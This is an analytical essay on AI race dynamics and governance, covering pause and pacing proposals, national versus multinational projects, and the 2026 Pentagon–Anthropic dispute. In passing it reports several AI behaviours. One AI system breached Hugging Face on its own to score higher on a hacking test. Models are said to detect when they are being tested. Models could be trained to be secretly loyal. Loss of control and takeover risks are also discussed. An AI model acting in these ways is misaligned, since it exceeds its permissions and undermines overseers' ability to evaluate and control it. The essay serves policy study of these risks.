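Katzke and Futerman illustrate how a self-interested state might still choose to race. Suppose the US government thinks its own project has a 10% chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. But the example leaves out war. If going ahead also carried more than about an 11% chance of a ruinous war, holding back would be the safer choice.

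War may be less likely than this suggests. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research, particularly while most officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

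The disagreement about racing is partly about which game the two states are playing. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. They then lower the value of a shared race, because it is so dangerous, and the value of racing alone, because the winner may not dominate the others. They warn that only the ranking of the numbers matters.

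| Outcome for one state | Supporters of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Katzke and Futerman's version, each state prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. With their numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than one in nine. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum overstate how well their numbers support restraint. With those numbers, racing is just as good for a state as holding back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so any doubt that the rival will hold back is a reason to race.

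Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of holding back, whatever the first state does. For the first state, holding back is then worth 2.4 on average and racing is worth 2.6. But if racing would cut that chance to 20%, racing is worth only 1.4, and holding back is clearly better.

An openly declared American project would give China a strong reason to race to superintelligence, which it does not seem to be doing yet. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of a race in what Chinese officials say or do in public, and note that much of the talk of one comes from American technology companies. The US government has also let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, which it would be unlikely to do if it were determined to win a race. China could still be hiding a programme.

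### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes another way to prevent a race. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue in it that any state close to building superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert interference and cyberattacks and, if necessary, with missile strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every state expects sabotage, none has much to gain by rushing. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because they think rivals would move to stop it.

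Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves study but could fail in several ways. As AI gets better at finding and fixing security flaws, cyberattacks may stop working, which would leave only missiles. A government might misread what was happening inside a building and strike the wrong one. Deterrence also works only if governments believe the threat. And as methods and chips improve, developers may no longer need huge data centres, which would leave no obvious target. Deterrence could therefore work for some years, but not indefinitely.

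The argument is a particular problem for a centralised project, because one laboratory at a single site is easier to cripple than five companies with data centres spread across the country. Katzke and Futerman note that the extreme centralisation needed for good security would make the work more vulnerable to a single attack.

### Does a larger lead buy safety?

Supporters of a national project answer that a leader with no close rival can slow down without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could give up part of its lead to do safety work at the most dangerous moment. He argued that it could then negotiate a worldwide safety agreement from a position of strength.

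The value of a lead depends on how productive that safety work would be. At the faster rate in Bostrom's timing model, where the risk falls by 10% a year, using a one-year lead for safety work would lower a 20% risk only to 18%. Aschenbrenner expects much more, since by then thousands of AI systems could be doing safety research. If he is right, a few months might achieve as much as a decade of ordinary work, but the researchers would have to trust the systems they were trying to make safe.

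A national project might also increase enmity between rivals faster than it increased its lead over them. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, when everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. A lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster. If centralisation raised the lead to 0.4 but doubled enmity to 1, safety would fall to 0.4 and the chance of disaster would rise to 60%.

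Rendall and colleagues doubt that the leader would use its time well. The plan assumes that China would neither attack nor refuse American terms, and that the US government would consider safety important. They point out that the Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would follow human intentions.

### When the state is the danger

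A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners who tried to seize power in Moscow failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Leaders with sufficiently capable AI might need far fewer soldiers and officials, so such a refusal would matter less.

Hadshar and Davidson argue that a single project would make such a coup easier. Its leaders could keep the best models to themselves, since no competitor would have anything similar. Someone could also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and this might go unnoticed because fewer outside experts could examine the model. Katzke and Futerman add that an AI powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would give whoever controlled it the same advantage over the rest of their own country. They therefore think an American project meant to defend democracy against China could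 end democracy in the United States.

Private control doesn't remove the danger of a coup, because the head of a company could attempt one too. But a company would have to overcome the state, its competitors and the courts, while a government in charge of the only AI project already commands the army and the police.

Censorship would require much less than a coup. China already makes companies test a chatbot's political answers before launch. A July 2025 US executive order directed federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Its supporters saw this as a remedy for political bias, and companies remained free to sell other models to the public. If the state ran the only frontier project, any official definition of neutrality would apply to everyone, and users could not turn to an equally capable rival.

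In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian governments had usually softened when a leader died and a less committed one took over, or when people could see that freer countries were doing better. Better surveillance and longer-lived leaders would weaken the first pressure, and a world government would remove the second. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a worldwide totalitarian state would emerge within a thousand years and last a thousand more. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of countries did not shrink, and rose to 25% if only one remained.

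These are only Caplan's guesses, but they show that the form of national control he had most reason to fear was one government racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the rest, because its success would create the conditions he considered most dangerous. If many governments each license their own developers, the number of independent countries stays the same.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

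In 2026, an AI company's safety limits conflicted with what the state wanted. Anthropic sold its model Claude to the US military under terms that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion. In January, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused.

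President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In a post quoted by Built In, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered it removed within 180 days.

The Pentagon argues that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. The department also had a practical worry. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court found restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way.

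Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that it had the right to refuse terms it considered unsafe. The Pentagon could have bought a different model, but it went further and called the company a security risk, which kept contractors from using Claude in their military work.

The courts have split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of two designations. According to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*, she accepted that judges should defer to the government on national security but found that the government had acted to punish a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) adds that she pointed to the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with Anthropic, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage.

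On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. It held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expected the court to agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026), but the court had not decided by 20 November.

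Whoever is right about the law, the public learned of the disagreement because the developer was a separate company that could refuse and then sue. Inside a state project, the same two limits, on weapons and surveillance, would be internal policy. A secretary could drop them by memo, and there might be nobody with standing to sue. The Pentagon's supporters can reply that elected officials should make such decisions, and that a company able to refuse the state over surveillance could just as easily refuse a sensible safety rule. A legislature could address both concerns by writing the limits into law, where they would bind the armed forces and every supplier.

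### Which safeguards would last?

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards for a centralised project, mainly against honest mistakes, but leaves aside the danger of concentrated power. The table's last column covers the case of a government that wants to remove the safeguards, and its last two rows come from Forethought.

| Safeguard | How it would work | What a hostile government could do |
|---|---|---|
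| Reporting and dissent | Staff report dangerous abilities and can object anonymously | Classify the reports and prosecute anyone who leaks them |
| Power to pause | Any technician can stop a training run, but a longer pause needs senior approval | Overrule the pause and replace the technician |
| Independent board | Experts approve new training runs and uses, with powers granted by Congress | Fill the board with loyalists |
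| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks compliance and another estimates the danger | Dismiss both teams |
| Geopolitics division | Staff track rivals and plan for crises, including a power grab within the project | Order it to stop |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check whether states obey an AI treaty | Cut its budget, though other countries could use what it had published |
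| Limits on automated research | The board decides what AI may do without human approval | Change the limits |
| Access for outside companies | Many companies adapt and sell the project's models | Withdraw access, but not copies that companies already hold |
| Several separate projects | No single group controls all frontier AI | Take over each of them |

Several of these measures would make accidents less likely under a government that wanted them to work. Toyota lets any worker on a production line pull a cord to stop it, and Hastings-Woodhouse would give AI technicians similar authority. Before each major step, the technical staff would have to persuade the board that going ahead was safe, and approval would require more than a bare majority of votes. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the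 project would probably have to pause.

Recent history suggests that overseers have little protection from a government that wants to remove them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the bodies on which Hastings-Woodhouse models the board. An act of Congress would make the board harder to abolish, but a president could still try to choose who sat on it.

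The safeguards most likely to last are those that leave power or information in other people's hands. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a government could require the leading project to sell its rivals models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Once rivals had their own copies, a later government would have to track down every one to restore the monopoly. But the copies would be harder to protect from theft and could help someone build a weapon. Selling them would therefore reduce the risk of dictatorship but increase the risk of misuse, and the right balance depends on which danger is greater.

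Katzke and Futerman propose building a safeguard into the AI itself. Just as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, a superintelligence might need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Such a system could resist a would-be dictator even without inspectors. But whoever controls the project could retrain it to obey them, and an AI that its operators could not retrain would be dangerous if its principles were wrong.

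## Can AI be held back without a state takeover?

Frontier AI could develop more slowly without one government taking charge of it. A company can delay its own models, a regulator or an insurer can hold a model back until it is safer, and several countries can limit development together. The table compares six arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What triggers restraint | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
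| A leading company waits | Its executives | Their own concerns | Their own decision, or a rival catching up |
| Release only after tests | A regulator or the developer | Failed tests | Passed tests |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer | A risk it won't cover | Precautions that satisfy it |
| A public developer | A government, for its own models only | Official policy | Official policy |
| A multinational project | Member states, by weighted vote | Too few votes to deploy a model | A two-thirds vote |
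| An international ban | The states that sign | The treaty | A new agreement |

The multinational project and the ban would give governments at least as much power over AI as a national takeover would, but no single government would hold all of it.

### When a leading company waits

In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on developers to slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to protect the model's files better against theft and to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He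 called six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run in January will presumably use methods improved by six more weeks of work.

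The delay could still make the model safer if Anthropic uses the six weeks to build better safeguards, even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety.

Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The table shows how much time such measures might gain.

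| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to AI that fully automates AI research, 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence |
| Cap of 15% on computing for capabilities research | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

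The estimates for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). They explain that a company waiting to use its newest model can carry on with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, whereas Amodei hoped in September for "an extra year or two". But Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and the other estimates come from the project itself, so the figures don't independently confirm one another.

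*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to improve AI capabilities. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. In one example, a company cuts the share it uses to improve capabilities from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean think the year gained would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more lasting system.

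Bostrom finds a pause by a single company relatively attractive because it needs no new authority. Whether the pause works depends on the company's rivals. If the danger is very clear, a competitor that catches up might agree to wait too. But he notes that any lead is currently only months long, and that it's unclear who has it.

Voluntary delays are also hard to predict. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause its training. An AI system had carried out the breach on its own to score higher on a hacking test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought they were not yet using the extra time for serious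 preventative controls.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is leading the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that keeps companies in their current positions could benefit the leader. The objection is weaker if only Anthropic delays, because that reduces its lead.

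OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that all developers stop at an agreed level of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until researchers reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

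### Go fast, then stop before release

Bostrom's basic timing formula assumes that safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate. His more detailed version separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to speed up sharply once researchers can study the finished system and use its help, then slow as the easy problems run out. The table shows one of his eight scenarios, with the last column calculated from his rates.

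| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Share of remaining risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 5 years | 10% | 41% |
| First work on the finished system | 3.6 months | 70% | 30% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 10% | 41% |
| Basic research | No limit | 2% | 2% a year |

In this scenario, the first 3.6 months of work with the finished system achieve as much as nearly three and a half years of earlier work. So it can be best to reach AGI quickly and then pause, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

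The next table shows the best pause in this scenario for two cases, one where AGI takes five years whatever anyone does and one where society could have it immediately. The second case isn't possible, but it shows the direction of the incentives. Bostrom keeps the assumptions about discounting, better quality of life and risk aversion from his simpler model, and the risks at launch follow from his rates.

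| Initial risk | Time until AGI | Best pause | Total wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 3.6 months | 5.3 years | 8% |
| 20% | None | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 5 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 15% |
| 50% | None | 4.1 years | 4.1 years | 20% |

Hurrying brings the launch forward by about two to four years but makes it more dangerous. Under Bostrom's calculation, hurrying is still better in both cases because only people alive today are counted. If the initial risk is 80%, hurrying is no longer better, and the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for three more.

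The burst of safety progress is an assumption. Without it, the same preferences would call for a wait of 8.4 years from an initial risk of 50%, about twice as long as when society hurries. Nearly finished AI could also make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled once AGI was available, the best pause would usually be shorter.

The plan also relies on developers stopping when the system is most valuable. By then a company may have investors to repay, and a government may see a chance to gain a military advantage. Hurrying would also use up years that could be spent writing laws and negotiating with other countries. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help, and thinks making the risk very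 small will take many years.

### What tests can tell a regulator

A fixed pause is the same length whether the system turns out to be safe or dangerous, so Bostrom adds tests to his model and lets the launch decision depend on the results. The initial risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and nobody knows which. Developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a risk of *r* fails a test with probability *r*.

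Such tests are good at identifying very dangerous systems but poor at telling moderately dangerous ones apart. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a risk of 20% or 80%. After two passes, the chance that it is the 80% system falls from 50% to about 6%. If the possible risks are instead 10% and 20%, two passes lower the chance that it is the more dangerous system only from 50% to about 44%. These calculations leave out any safety improvements between tests. More tests would help, but on the schedule above, developers would complete only about two in the first 1.3 years.

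This limit follows from the kind of test Bostrom assumes, and nobody has measured whether real tests would do better. Real tests could do worse if models detect that they are being tested.

Even weak tests can improve the decision about when to launch, provided those in charge act on the results. In the scenario above, using them lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, good results allow an earlier launch, so the average wait falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%.

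A regulator could make the results binding. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes "release gates", where officials could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before allowing a release. But these gates come too late if the developer already uses the model for its own research, or if thieves have copied it. Belfield therefore suggests that regulators might eventually approve large training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and some risky biological experiments.

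In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei likewise wants a law covering risk assessments, independent testing and limits on speed. He thinks the government should be able to block training and internal use as well as releases, through a well-defined process that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. Published criteria would at least let a developer see why it had failed and challenge the decision.

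### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require frontier developers to buy insurance against catastrophic accidents and leave much of the supervision to insurers. An insurer could charge riskier companies more, inspect their work, and refuse to cover any that ignored the precautions it required. If operating without insurance were illegal, that refusal would stop a developer much as a regulator's order could.

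Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. Trout finds that insurers have sometimes more than offset this by enforcing safety rules and funding research. In other industries, they have undercharged to win customers or settled for superficial safety checks. He expects insurance to work best where accidents are catastrophic and hurt people other than the company's customers, because ordinary market pressure does little to prevent such accidents.

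Trout proposes requiring AI developers to insure against only catastrophic risks, not routine ones. A single specialised insurer would cover the few leading developers, so it would not have to cut prices to keep their business. Ideally it would be a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Trout would bar a company from using an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else, because the company would still bear the risk itself. The members of a mutual would pay for each other's accidents, so they would have a reason to check each other's safety. They might also use their rules to keep out a new competitor, so a regulator would still have to supervise the insurer.

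Insurance fails for the largest disasters because nobody could pay for the damage. Suppose a developer must carry $20 billion of insurance for a model with a 1% chance of killing every American. The insurer expects to lose $200 million, so a precaution that halves the risk might lower the premium by about $100 million. If each life is valued at $10 million, the same precaution is worth $16.5 trillion to the public. The insurer would insist on cheap precautions, but it would have no financial reason to demand one that cost $1 billion.

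Amodei also rejects relying on liability alone and wants regulation as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is a vital tool but says its incentives don't line up well enough to ensure safety.

### A public developer alongside private ones

A government could build its own models without closing private companies. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods anyone can inspect. It was well behind the best models, but it showed that public institutions can train a large model openly.

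A public developer doesn't restrain other developers. It helps safety mainly by giving the state people who know how to train and test models and can judge what companies tell them. It could also give public services a fallback when private models are unsuitable. Hiring enough experts would be difficult, as Lockwood argues.

A public developer that tried to lead could make the race more dangerous. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, adding a sixth team raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 67%. A public laboratory that stayed behind the frontier and worked on tests and safeguards would avoid this, although voters might question paying for an inferior model.

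### A multinational project

Several governments could own an AI project together so that none controlled superintelligence alone. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which a group of countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which host essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could join.

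Members would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Training a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations outside the project would require the project's approval and a demonstration that the model could not do much to automate AI research. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States. Every founding government would have access to switches to shut down the centres and would hold one part of the encrypted model.

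The monopoly is meant to let the project slow down at the most dangerous stage without a competitor overtaking it. Forethought thinks that even pauses of a few months could be extremely valuable.

The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would together own 15%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Deploying a model would need two-thirds of the votes, which the nine founders together would only just have. Any group with more than a third of the votes could therefore block deployment, which would make restraint the default.

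This protection could fail because companies could buy some of the other shares but would not get votes. If they bought the whole 23% set aside for later investors and those shares didn't count toward the vote total, the United States would hold about 67.5% of the votes and could deploy a model by itself. The proposal's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty leaves this condition out.

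Members would have to replace the arrangement within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This deadline would prevent the initial voting shares from becoming permanent by accident, but the most powerful countries would still have the strongest position in negotiating the replacement.

Such a project might never begin, because the United States could refuse to let foreigners switch off its computers. It could also alarm countries outside it, as a national project would. Forethought proposes offering outsiders a share of the profits if they don't train large models of their own, but calls the project only tentatively desirable. The proposal's author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to lead companies to solve alignment.

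Belfield would start smaller, with a pilot project between the US government, its allies and companies. Participants would get scarce AI chips for joining. He warns that his plans depend on frontier training needing huge, visible data centres, so better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the plans.

### A worldwide ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for an international ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), because they think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom describes the ban as covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The book suggests international monitoring might have to start with anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

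The treaty would have no end date, although Bostrom thinks Yudkowsky and Soares favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest that genetically engineered, exceptionally intelligent people might one day help to do it safely. Even Bostrom's reasoning leads to a very long ban if one accepts their estimate of the danger and expects little from safety work in the next few decades. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, his basic formula implies launching at once.

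Lifland wants the United States to stop AI research, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then seek an agreement to slow down together. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. Bostrom describes a more limited agreement for a time when American and Chinese projects are about equally advanced. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

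### Pausing at the wrong time

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He does not estimate how likely each is, but he considers many of them plausible.

If a pause comes too early and seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse another when it would help more. Unheeded warnings can have a similar effect if no disaster follows. Progress in chips and algorithms could also continue during the pause. Suppose that each year this progress triples what developers can do with the same budget. After a three-year pause, they could make a 27-fold jump at once, and nobody would have had a chance to learn from the models in between.

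Supporters of an early pause answer that waiting for the perfect moment is also dangerous, because nobody may recognise it in time. The jump in AI progress after a pause can be made smaller by limiting research as well as training, as Larsen and Dean's cap does, and by lifting the limits in steps. Publishing the criteria for starting a pause would also make it harder to dismiss as a panic. But even a well-timed pause prolongs other dangers that better AI might reduce.

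The politics could also go wrong. Bostrom worries about rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger, a recession that makes people more hostile to one another, and campaigners who turn violent. AI companies might respond by uniting defensively and sidelining their safety researchers. A cap on research computing should do less economic damage than a complete halt, because companies could sell more of their existing services.

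### Work that moves elsewhere

If one country stops, the work may continue in secret or in another country that is less careful. Bostrom also fears that a halt would exempt national security work. Researchers and computers would then move from civilian companies to the armed forces, where fewer outsiders could examine the work and someone might use it to seize power. A country might also cheat on an international agreement because it expected others to.

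Mowshowitz reports that Amodei responds to the risk of falling behind China by saying that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Amodei and Mowshowitz both support bills to tighten chip controls. A lead of 6 to 12 months could allow a short pause, but not the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nevertheless suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, before an international agreement.

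Each side would need proof that the others had stopped. Anthropic made the same point about companies when it called for a way to coordinate a slowdown. It said all the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

Belfield describes one way to check for secret training runs. An auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for such a run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what for. Countries that refused inspections could lose access to advanced chips.

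Removing the military exemption would address Bostrom's fear most directly, but a government is unlikely to stop its own military programme while its rivals continue theirs. Ending the exemption therefore probably requires an international agreement with inspections of military sites, which armies have long been reluctant to allow.

### Controls that become permanent

An authority strong enough to enforce a pause might use its powers for other purposes. Bostrom fears this could push the world towards totalitarianism, especially if the authority were global.

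Supporters can answer that inspectors would monitor chips rather than people. Belfield notes that many of the steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies worldwide, while each controlled nuclear product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Monitoring only the largest data centres would not require reading anyone's messages.

That answer works for a limit on large training runs but is less convincing for a ban on research into algorithms, which a few people can do with a whiteboard. The longer a pause lasts, the less computing power a dangerous model may need. In Bostrom's extreme case, people could eventually run superintelligence on ordinary computers, and nobody could enforce the ban unless inspectors monitored everyone's machines. A law that limited inspectors to large data centres and made their powers expire with the pause would prevent much of the abuse,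 but it could not sustain a ban for generations.

### A pause that never ends

A pause can become permanent even if nobody wants it to. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. On the day of the launch, the danger is immediate and most of the benefits are far off, so leaders may postpone it, then postpone it again on the next date. Healthier successors may also replace leaders by the time they are old, so the people in charge could always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

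Competition would probably break this cycle unless one dominant developer or an international body controlled the date.

If a pause has an expiry date, it ends when the legislature does nothing, instead of continuing. Suppose the legislature has a 5% chance each year of repealing a permanent restriction. The restriction then has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. If it instead expires every year and has an 80% chance of renewal each time, that chance falls to 11%.

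But an expiry date can end a pause while the danger remains, which is why Ord prefers a moratorium. Every developer would also know when to be ready to race. Published criteria, such as Pachocki's milestone, deal with both problems if researchers can agree on what counts as meeting them. Bostrom doubts that anyone can yet write them precisely enough. Until someone can, a legislature could set a date for a public vote on whether to continue the pause and require the regulator to report beforehand on what it had achieved. The report would show whether safety work had stalled. If it had, the legislature would have to decide whether to resume development anyway or keep waiting for a different approach.
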